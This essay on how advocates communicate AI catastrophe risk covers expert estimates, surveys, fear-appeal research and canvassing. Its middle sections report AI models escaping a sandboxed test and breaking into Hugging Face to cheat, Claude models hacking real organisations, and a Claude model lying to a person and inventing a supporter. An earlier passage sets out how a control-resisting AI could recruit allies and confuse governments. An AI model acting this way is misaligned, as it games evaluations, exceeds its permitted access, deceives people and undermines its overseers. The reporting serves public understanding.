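Following Christiano's advice would be expensive for OpenAI, which should ease suspicion about his seat on its board. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security is too weak to prevent theft. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view. He has also changed his mind. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026),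 he long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. That change should give his warning more weight than one from someone who has always been pessimistic.

Journalists made Christiano's claims stronger when they shortened them. Wells's subtitle was that AI will probably kill most of us, but in the opening that Wells quotes, Christiano said many people were reasonably likely to die if a takeover happened. If the chance of a takeover were 30% and the chance of mass death after one were 60%, the chance of mass death from a takeover would be 18%.

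Constantin's headline has the same problem to a lesser degree. Christiano said the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which someone who put the risk at 6% could also have said.

Passing on an expert's reasoning also helps, because a listener who distrusts OpenAI can still judge it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's argument that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI or the government was causing the trouble. This argument helps with the weakest part of the 118-word script, which explains why an AI would have a reason to stop people but barely explains how it could.

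### Five per cent or sixteen

A survey avoids the main problem with a list of signatures because it also includes experts who aren't worried. In 2023, Grace and other researchers surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about extinction in several ways. In one version, they asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares.

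The gap between the mean and the median comes from a worried minority. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 45 and 70%. Their median, the middle value, is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, as in the real survey. The two highest answers account for 115 of the 162 points in the total. If the highest answer were 100% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 19.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

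An advocate can quote the mean of the experts' answers, about one in six, which is the odds in Russian roulette, while a sceptic can quote the median, one in twenty. The median better describes a typical researcher, so it is wrong to say that the typical researcher thinks the risk is 16%. The mean is still useful, because somebody who trusts all the researchers equally should adopt the average of their answers.

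Even the median can give two different impressions, because at least half the researchers said 5% or more and at least half said 5% or less. Each side will prefer one of these true statements.

The question also had no deadline, and it covered disempowerment as well as extinction. "Experts think there's a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone" therefore misstates the outcome, and a listener may think it refers to the next few years. Hinton has given different estimates for different outcomes. He told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% risk of extinction was "a not unreasonable estimate", while Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years. These estimates don't conflict, since a catastrophe can leave survivors.

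Hinton added that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but nobody has comparable records of what happens when a civilisation builds superhuman AI. The researchers' answers are informed guesses, and quoting them to a decimal place makes them sound like measurements.

Probabilities may also work poorly in a doorstep conversation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the way researchers talk about them as "utterly foreign" to most people. A low number can also backfire, as the experts' 5% may have in the AI Impacts polls.

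### Would you board the plane?

In 2023 the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin popularised a comparison that makes a small probability feel large. They asked people to imagine boarding a plane if half the engineers who built it said there was at least a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone. Nobody would get on. They then said half of AI researchers thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction.

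The figure came from a survey of just over 700 researchers in 2022, and critics objected to how Harris and Raskin reported it. Fewer than a quarter of those researchers answered the question that produced the 10%, which was specifically about people failing to control AI. The median answer to a broader question about extinction from AI was 5%. That is odd, because the broader risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, but different people answered the two questions and the groups were small. Only about one in six of the invited researchers replied. Both questions also covered severe disempowerment, which people usually leave out when they give the short version of the comparison.

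Calling these people the engineers who built the plane also overstates their role. The survey went to people who had published at two big machine learning conferences, and many of them were academics who studied the field but had never worked on the most advanced systems.

The correct number would hardly have weakened the comparison, because few people would board a plane with a 5% or even a 1% chance of crashing. Harris and Raskin gained almost nothing from the higher figure and gave critics an easy way to dismiss the argument.

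The comparison has deeper problems than the number, however. Aircraft engineers have test results and crash records, so an estimate of 10% from them would mean something had gone badly wrong. A passenger who skips a flight can also take the next one and lose only a few hours, whereas giving up advanced AI would mean giving up whatever it might do for medicine. Somebody who is dying may reasonably accept a risk that a holidaymaker wouldn't. And while a passenger can refuse to board, one person can't opt out of the risks of AI, because companies are building it for everybody at once. Advocates like that last difference because it raises the question of who gave the companies permission to go ahead.

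A speaker could fairly say, "In a 2023 survey, half the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 5% chance that AI would wipe us out or permanently take away our power. Would you board a plane with those odds?" This takes about fifteen seconds to say, and the speaker can fully defend the first sentence.

### Replacing executives with an incident

In late July 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested expert warnings against a real incident, more or less by accident. It played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. The script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

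Over the next few weeks, more details emerged about an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with a simple account of the incident. It tested the new script on 13 and 20 August and reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both conservatives and liberals. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident. Many were horrified by it, and a message that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

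The full script began with problems people already knew about, such as jobs and harm to children. It then covered the incident, possible future catastrophes and, finally, specific policies. These included government tests of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Some conservative men feared that China wouldn't restrain itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

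A dial test is good at finding the sentence that puts listeners off, but it can't show whether anyone still believes the message a week later. Focus group participants may influence one another in discussion, and the groups are usually small. In a group of ten, two unusually stubborn people make up a fifth of the result.

Engagious gives no group sizes or scores, so readers can't judge how big the "sizable" effect was. There was no control group, and the incident wasn't the only change between rounds. The consultancy also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and added an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could the news, because Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own between the two rounds. A proper test would use one script and randomly choose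 who hears the executives and who hears about Hugging Face.

The summary doesn't name a client either. Engagious was looking for "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so whoever paid for the work presumably wanted one. Engagious also wrote the scripts, which gives it a reason to report that the second script succeeded.

I would not expect the size of the effect to survive a larger study, but the direction is believable.

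It fits Lakshya Jain's view at The Argument that the danger stays theoretical to people until they see its effects. Hou and colleagues' readers didn't become clearly more worried about losing control of AI after reading about AI blackmail, but the blackmail happened in staged tests, while Hugging Face was a real victim.

### What the AI systems did

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It had cut the models off from the internet and reduced their usual safeguards to measure everything they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls, communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of this activity.

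The models were mainly trying to cheat on a very hard test by looking for the answers. OpenAI (2026) had described them in July as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. The break-in didn't improve their scores. Some copies of the models refused to take part, and one wrote that the others' conduct was clearly unethical.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its own models were responsible.

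For a short script, the incident is better evidence than the robot vacuum cleaner. It supports the goals step, since the models pursued a good result in a way their makers didn't want, and it supports the ability step much more strongly than a vacuum cleaner that drives backwards. Some copies also began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful later, which resembles instrumental convergence. The incident doesn't show a system resisting shutdown. People found the activity and stopped it, and a sceptic can fairly say that this is how engineers learn to make technology safe. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot".

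Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The company at first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

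On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth case and took a harsher view, saying the models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly pursued their task. The company wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It still found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence.

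Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, in a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access. Christiano, who used this case in Toronto, said the model lied to a person who stood in its way and invented a supporter to put pressure on that person. The claim that Claude hid nothing can therefore cover only the four cases in Anthropic's own assessment.

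### Getting it into one sentence

Headline writers, like a speaker with only a minute, have to be both brief and accurate. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) is short and correct. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) is livelier but misleading, because the test environment was open and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape.

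Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, come closer to being accurate, because OpenAI's models did break out, and the rest of the headline correctly says they did so to cheat on a test. But "secretly" is doubtful, because Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the models tried to disguise their cheating but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Engagious's script, which featured "deception", has the same weakness.

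| One-sentence version | How it holds up |
|---|---|
| "OpenAI's models got out of a sealed test and broke into another company to cheat." | Accurate |
| "An AI escaped and tried to take over." | Overclaims. The models were after test answers |
| "ChatGPT hacked a company." | Misleading. An unreleased model did most of it, with safeguards reduced |
| "Claude broke into real organisations during tests that wrongly had internet access." | Accurate |
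| "Claude escaped onto the internet." | Overclaims. The connection was already open |
| "It was only a set-up mistake." | Underclaims. Anthropic later found reckless behaviour too |

The accurate version of the OpenAI incident has 15 words, four fewer than the vacuum cleaner example. It also includes the motive, which was to pass a test, so a listener doesn't need to ask why the AI did it.

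## Fear, hope and stories about individuals

The break-in at Hugging Face horrified many people in Engagious's groups, and Engagious found that the message about it persuaded them. But somebody who feels scared and helpless may prefer to change the subject. Researchers have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns, and a few have now tested frightening messages about AI.

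### How a frightened listener decides

A fear appeal is a message that stresses a danger so that people will follow the speaker's advice. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach found in 1953 that it can fail when anxious listeners stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker, or play down the danger and forget what they heard.

The extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, is meant to predict when this will happen. In the model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely they are to suffer it. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

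Suppose an electrician tells a homeowner that her old wiring could start a fire. If she thinks new wiring would prevent one and she can afford it, she has the house rewired, which Witte calls danger control. If she can't afford it, she still has to sleep there, so she may decide that electricians always say this sort of thing. Witte calls this fear control, and it gets rid of her fear without fixing the wiring.

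Someone who hears on the doorstep that AI may kill everyone is closer to the second case, since they can't change what OpenAI does. If they answer "That's scaremongering", they may be controlling their fear, or they may not believe the claim. The answer sounds the same either way, but a frightened listener needs to hear what would help, while an unconvinced one needs better evidence of the danger.

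### What the health campaigns found

In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

| Fear appeals | Effect (Cohen's d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
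| With a statement that the advice works or that people can follow it | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending something people do once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending something people must keep doing | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |

The overall effect of 0.29 is nearly three times the average for metaphors in political messages. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who got the frightening message would be closer to its advice about 58% of the time.

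Frightening messages work better when they include a remedy, as the model predicts. But even those without one moved people slightly in the intended direction on average, contrary to the claim by some of the model's supporters that fear without a remedy backfires.

Raising a message's level of fear from moderate to high didn't clearly help or hurt. Across 21 samples, the difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that going beyond moderate fear has no value, but the interval is wide enough that there could be a fair-sized effect in either direction.

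The table combines two kinds of efficacy information, that the advice works and that people can follow it. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated them, using 158 comparisons that measured intentions or behaviour. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included the claim that the advice works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people they could follow the advice made little difference (0.29 with it and 0.31 without). On this evidence, an advocate gains more by explaining why a law would help than by promising that a phone call to Congress is easy. But the messages with and without these claims also differed in other ways, and only one experiment in the collection varied the two kinds of efficacy independently.

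AI is a harder case than most of these. About four-fifths of the messages concerned health, where people can usually protect themselves by taking the advice, but individuals can't protect themselves from a rogue AI in the same way. In Bigsby and Albarracín's data, fear appeals had an effect of 0.55 for cancer and only 0.06 for the environment. The earlier analysis, which also counted attitudes, found an effect of 0.24 for environmental and social topics. The two collections contain different studies, but the gap suggests that fear about a shared problem changes opinions more than behavior.

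Even in health, researchers seldom check what people do. Only one of the 54 articles covered by *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart led no more people to get a tetanus vaccination than a plain one. Critics quoted in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* think fear appeals work only in very rare cases. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both big analyses, disagrees, but she too recommended against using fear alone, according to *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), an American Psychological Association press release on Medical Xpress.

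### Three articles about AI

Johanna Roniger compared fear with hope in an experiment for a master's degree at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe because people misuse it or because it gets out of control. One covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

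| Question | Article with the strongest effect | How clear the result is |
|---|---|---|
| How great is the risk? | Fear | Mixed came second and hope third |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI? | Hope | All three beat the control group, but the gaps between them could be chance |
| Should developers pause some AI work for six months? | Fear | The clearest lead for any article on a policy question |

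Participants rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2% chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. If the groups were equal in size, that is roughly 6 and 27 people out of 300 in each. The article's readers were a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. These are large changes at the two ends of the scale, but more than 90% of the article's readers still chose a rating below 7.

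Readers in the experiment who felt more afraid were also more likely to want regulation, and the results don't support the conclusion that hope itself makes people want it. The hopeful article seems to have done slightly better because readers found it more credible and because it left them thinking that regulation would work, which Witte calls response efficacy. A speaker could get the same advantage without sounding cheerful.

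A survey supports this reading. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support regulation, while people who trusted companies to develop it safely were less likely to. A listener who thinks governments are incompetent may agree that AI is dangerous and still see no point in a new agency. Roniger noticed a similar pattern among Republicans, who saw more risk than other people but were less keen on regulating AI.

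Readers who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause, which makes sense because there is less reason to stop if other people are already solving the problem. Campaigners who want a pause may therefore need a different tone from those who want safety tests, even if they agree about the danger.

The frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read about the risks or bring them up in conversation.

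Roniger acknowledges the study's weaknesses. She wrote the articles herself, one for each tone, so something other than emotion could explain the differences. She tried to address this by asking readers what they felt, but she couldn't assign feelings at random, and readers who already wanted a pause may have been more likely to report fear. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

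Fear may also need to be distinguished from dread, the feeling that something terrible is coming and can't be avoided. In a survey of 418 British people, fear about climate change was associated with more support for climate policies, and dread with less. *Defeatism as Disempowerment* similarly complains that, in AI campaigning, people who take the risks seriously often write as if anything short of defeatism would understate them. Saying "We will probably all die" tells people about the threat while implying that nothing can be done about it.

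Some commentators worry that frightened listeners may turn to violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack by somebody who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the chat server of the campaign group PauseAI. The article suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about AI without a broad movement behind the warnings. PauseAI condemned the attack. One case can't show what caused the violence, but it is a reason to give frightened people something lawful and useful to do.

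### One victim or a statistic

Charities often show a photograph of one hungry child instead of a statistic about a million hungry children. They rely on the identifiable victim effect, in which people care more about a particular victim than about an unknown or statistical one.

The effect may not require a name or a face. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003), some people lost money and others could compensate them. People gave more if the losers had already been selected at random than if the selection was still to come, although they knew nothing else about them. In a second experiment, people gave more to a housing charity when it had already chosen the family who would benefit.

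This is awkward for anybody warning about a disaster that hasn't happened, because the victims usually aren't known yet. Extinction is an exception, since it would kill everyone, including the listener, but the speaker still can't point to a person it has happened to. A story about one death also leaves out the scale, which is the reason to worry about extinction more than about a car crash.

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a team led by Tabi Ward tested whether the effect works for AI. They wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another with statistics about the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern before and after.

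Concern rose after every kind of story, and rose more after stories about individuals. The difference was 0.06 on the researchers' measure of concern, with a standard error of 0.03. Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 60, so it is probably real, but 0.06 is tiny on any ordinary rating scale. The rise after every story is less informative, because nobody read an unrelated story for comparison.

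The researchers attribute the gap to vividness. Readers rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 gap. They call this full mediation because the remaining 0.02 could be chance. But they didn't assign vividness at random, so it's also possible that becoming worried made people remember the story as more vivid.

The most useful story for advocates is the one about chemical weapons. The other three came from news reports, but the researchers invented this one, about a future victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. It was still the most compelling of all, which suggests that victims don't have to be real to move people.

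It doesn't test a story about loss of control, though. Nerve agents exist and have killed people, so readers could use what they knew of real attacks to imagine the details. The story also involves a person using AI as a weapon, which more Americans already fear than AI acting alone. With only one invented story, nobody can tell whether it was compelling because it was invented or because of its subject. A better test would give some readers a story about one person in a world where people had lost control of AI, and give others statistics about the same events.

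A reader of the study doubted that this would go well, arguing that takeover stories have to be specific to be vivid and that specific ones seem to backfire.

The effect is also in some doubt. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, reported that teaching people about the effect made them give less to an individual and no more to larger groups. But FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2024 attempt by Maier and others that found no sign of the effect. Researchers who repeated another well-known experiment with about 2,000 Americans also found no difference in willingness to give. Ward's study measured concern, not donations, so these failures don't refute it, but they make it unwise to build a campaign on a gap of 0.06 before someone else has replicated it.

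### Does talk of extinction make people look away?

Extinction came last among the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested. One of their explanations is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They write that a title as stark as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention but then sets off psychological defences, so most people will probably dismiss it.

Trippenbach and colleagues take this from terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people know they will die and would be terrified if they dwelt on it, so they protect themselves. At first they push the thought away or find reasons why it doesn't apply to them yet. Once they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they hold more tightly to whatever makes life feel meaningful, such as their country, their religion or their self-esteem.

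In a classic experiment, Americans who imagined their own deaths went on to express more pro-American views than those who imagined watching television. Hundreds of studies reported similar results, but careful attempts to repeat them have mostly failed:

| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many Labs 4 | 2,220 in 21 American laboratories | No effect, with or without the original researchers' advice |
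| Sætrevik and Sjåstad | 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans | No effect on patriotism in either experiment |
| Rife et al. | 3,447 in 22 laboratories | Reminders of death did make people think about death |

*Many Labs 4* (2019) is the most damaging, because half the laboratories followed the original researchers' advice and still did not find the effect. The team acknowledged that the right conditions might no longer exist, or that researchers might not yet understand them. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a reanalysis of the data under many different assumptions, most of which gave evidence against the effect. Sætrevik and Sjåstad then failed to find it in two more attempts, reported in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*.

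The successful replication by Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, gives the theory only limited support. They tested whether reminding people of death brings death to mind, but not whether people then defend their beliefs. The reminder also worked better without a delay, whereas the theory says people push such thoughts away at first.

The older studies may have looked convincing because researchers published mainly their successes. Replication Index's *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* (2022) estimates that the studies had an average 14% chance of a significant result, yet 72% of the published results were significant. The psychologist who ran a dozen successful replications, and who has argued with the theory's supporters for decades, still thinks the basic effect is real.

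Even if it is, the theory doesn't clearly predict how a listener will respond to a warning about AI. According to the theory, people cling to the beliefs they already hold, so somebody who distrusts technology companies might come away more opposed to them.

Tannenbaum and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because 89 of their samples received messages that used the word "death". When researchers measured the result on the same day, those messages had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't mention death. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap that big about one time in 50. Tannenbaum and colleagues count the two effects as equal because their confidence intervals overlap, though only just, and they say other analyses gave the same result. The messages also differed in subject, but mentioning death may well make a message somewhat less persuasive on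 the day, although on average it didn't turn people against the advice.

Nobody seems to have tested the avoidance claim on AI messages. Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people preferred, but not why. The most closely related results are mostly evidence against the claim. Fewer people called the risk extremely low after reading Roniger's frightening article, and Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made readers think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. But readers found Roniger's frightening article less credible, which could be a defence against fear or a sensible reaction to a one-sided article.

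However, canvassers could test the claim better than psychologists have, because paid participants can't avoid a message by closing the door. Canvassers could toss a coin before each door to choose between saying "AI could kill everyone" and "we could lose control of AI for good", keep the rest of the script the same and record how long people stay.

### How frightening to be in a minute

A short script about losing control of AI is already frightening, so the speaker has little reason to add corpses. The time is better spent on a remedy and on why it would help, before the speaker gets to any request for action:

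> If we lost control of a system like that, we might never get it back. But governments can make companies test for the warning signs before they release anything, and that would give us a chance to stop in time.

The words "a chance" matter because nobody has shown that tests would catch every dangerous system. Promising that a law will fix the problem may win more support, but that extra support would depend on a claim the speaker doesn't know to be true.

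Stories need the same care, because adding detail can make a story seem more likely when it actually makes it less likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Suppose a speaker thinks there is a 5% chance of losing control of AI, and that one in ten of those cases would involve an engineered virus. The chance of the virus story is then 0.5%. But a listener can picture a virus and can't picture "losing control", so they may leave thinking the virus story is the more likely of the two.

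The same detail can push a sceptic's estimate too low. A sceptic who knows why that virus wouldn't work may dismiss the other 4.5% too. A speaker can guard against both mistakes by saying "There are many ways this could happen, and I don't know which is most likely" before describing one.

Ward's team admitted that vividness can go too far, and suggested that the television series *Chernobyl* may have done this for nuclear power. One reader replied that raising concern is a good goal only if people come away understanding something true. By that standard, a speaker can use the invented victim of the nerve agent only if they say she is invented.

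## Opening the conversation, answering objections and asking for action

A script doesn't account for the listener's replies, which should decide what the advocate says next. Usually the advocate opens with a question, listens, explains, answers an objection and then asks the listener to do something. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence, though mostly on topics other than AI. The most detailed account of such conversations about AI comes from a volunteer handing out flyers in Manhattan.

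### Five shifts for a candidate

In spring 2026 the volunteer canvassed for Alex Bores, who had championed New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, and was running in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. He had canvassed for about 160 hours since 2020, including around five shifts for Bores over a month. He counted a conversation as persuasive if the voter took a leaflet or gave a name and postcode, and if he also judged the voter at least 15% more likely to choose Bores. He had four to eight such conversations an hour.

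He was surprised that about 90% of his voters had the full conversation about AI. Canvassers normally find out what a voter cares about and connect the candidate to that, but he could start with AI. He told people "we could lose control over it" and "the labs developing it don't even know how it works", and that the companies were in an arms race. Going by 2025, he had expected voters to say that AI was a word predictor or a bubble.

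His count is probably too high. If he meant 15 percentage points, four to eight such conversations an hour would produce 0.6 to 1.2 extra votes. *Gears for political races*, by another volunteer on the campaign, reports that canvassers' offhand estimates were about one vote an hour. After allowing for polite voters and optimistic volunteers, its author lowered the estimate to a third of a vote an hour for a good canvasser and a tenth for a poor one. Both volunteers' estimates are guesses, because neither went back to the voters to check.

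The same post describes a quicker pitch that has nothing to do with AI risk. The canvasser told voters that one of Donald Trump's biggest donors was funding a $10 million campaign against Bores. The pitch took about thirty seconds, and some voters said that was all they needed to hear.

Bores lost in June. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the result wasn't a vote against AI safety, and voters worried about AI had less reason to prefer Bores. A campaigner at the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the industry's attacks on him caused a backlash. Nobody can separate the effect of the street conversations from that of the money spent on the race.

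*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) examined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on general election votes is zero. Contact many months beforehand sometimes worked, but the effect faded by election day. The paper found meaningful effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. The Manhattan race was a primary, so the volunteer's success is plausible, but the same conversation may be much less useful in a contest between a Democrat and a Republican.

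### What voters mean by losing control

Some readers of the volunteer's account doubted that voters had understood him. One argued that most people who dislike AI dislike what companies, employers and governments do with it. They have no say over this, so "we could lose control" may sound to them like a complaint about their employer's new software. A commenter was reminded of a similar misunderstanding about UFOs. Astronomers worried about "the UFO problem", meaning that people believed in alien spaceships, and UFO enthusiasts concluded that the astronomers believed in them too.

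The volunteer replied that he was asking for votes for a candidate who would hold AI companies accountable for mass damage, and that no one had to rank extinction above unemployment to vote that way. People can want the same thing for different reasons, as UFO enthusiasts and astronomers can both want better telescopes. That is a good answer for a campaign, because a vote counts the same whatever the reason for it. But it doesn't establish what the voters believed. An advocate who wants people to understand the danger could ask, "What do you think losing control would look like?"

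The volunteer's conclusions are mainly about college-educated voters, and come only from those willing to stop for a political flyer. *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI* describes a survey of a wider range of people. The surveyor and two friends questioned 101 people in person in New York and New Jersey, about half of them by ringing doorbells, and deliberately included poorer neighbourhoods. About ten answered in Spanish. Of the 96 who gave an opinion on superhuman AI, only two wanted companies to develop it under current rules or as fast as possible.

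That suggests the worry isn't confined to graduates, but the survey didn't test whether a conversation changes anyone's mind. The surveyor also suspected that many people who were excited about AI didn't believe superhuman AI was possible.

### The first question

PauseAI suggests that its volunteers set up a table with a sign reading "AI could lead to human extinction. Change my mind." The sign will stop people who enjoy an argument, but it also invites them to take the other side before they have heard anything. The Manhattan volunteer summed up his approach as "I am alarmed, do you share in my alarm?" This question is friendlier, but it hints at the answer he wants, so he learns little from a "yes".

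A neutral question such as "What do you make of AI?" gives the advocate more to respond to. Street campaigners report that passers-by are often suspicious at first because they think the campaigner is promoting AI, so it helps to begin with "I'm worried about AI".

The question should also be short. The New York surveyor asked whether people would be more likely to support a politician who wanted "limits on developing more powerful AI". Some people who hated AI answered "much less likely", apparently because they remembered "more powerful AI" and forgot "limits". The surveyor had first asked about "controls", but at least one person thought this meant politicians would control the AIs. Self-driving cars were often the most helpful example for the few people who had never heard of AI.

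### Listening and telling stories

The Center for AI Safety tells advocates to listen first because the other person's worries can lead naturally to the advocates' own. It connects unemployment with people losing control over their lives, and biased systems with AI failing to learn what we want. The second connection is sound, but the first relies on the ambiguity that bothered the volunteer's readers, since losing a job to a machine that obeys your employer is very different from nobody being able to control the machine.

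The best evidence on doorstep persuasion comes from deep canvassing, in which canvassers ask for people's views without judging them and exchange personal stories. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested it in South Florida. Fifty-six canvassers visited 501 voters, who were randomly assigned to a conversation about either transgender people or recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters about a time when they had been judged for being different. These ten-minute conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and voters were still more accepting three months later. The researchers measured opinions in what looked like an unrelated online survey, so voters had little reason to try to please the canvasser.

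*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports a later set of experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, that tested which part of the conversation mattered. In the first experiment, some voters heard arguments in favour of unauthorised immigrants, some heard the arguments and also exchanged stories with the canvasser, and the rest had a short, unrelated chat. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. Adding the stories had a small effect (a Cohen's d of 0.08) that lasted at least four months. Voters who exchanged stories strongly supported an average of 33% of the pro-immigrant policies in the survey, compared with 29% for those who had the unrelated chat.

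These averages include people who opened the door and then declined to talk, so the effect on those who stayed was larger. But the conversations with stories averaged 11 minutes, compared with 5 for the others, so some of the benefit might have come from the extra time.

Listening well may not make a conversation much more persuasive. *Listen for a change?* tested this in video conversations of about ten minutes between professional canvassers and 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers separately randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story and whether the canvasser listened well. The story changed attitudes for at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser, but the story worked just as well without it.

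Nobody seems to have tried deep canvassing on AI risk, and it may not transfer. The existing studies aimed to reduce prejudice against a group of people, and the stories helped voters imagine being in that group, but AI risk has no such group. An advocate could tell the true story of how she became worried, as the Center for AI Safety suggests, or ask about a time when a computer system made a mistake and nobody would overrule it. We can only guess whether either would persuade anyone. Listening is still worthwhile because she learns which objection to answer.

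### Facts from a chatbot

Experiments with chatbots suggest that facts persuade people better than stories do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI systems that tried to persuade them. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Talking with the AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

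The researchers randomly gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions. Telling it to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to use deep canvassing moved opinions less than that basic instruction did. Tailoring the conversation to the individual, in some cases by giving the AI the person's own reasons for their view, added less than half a percentage point on average.

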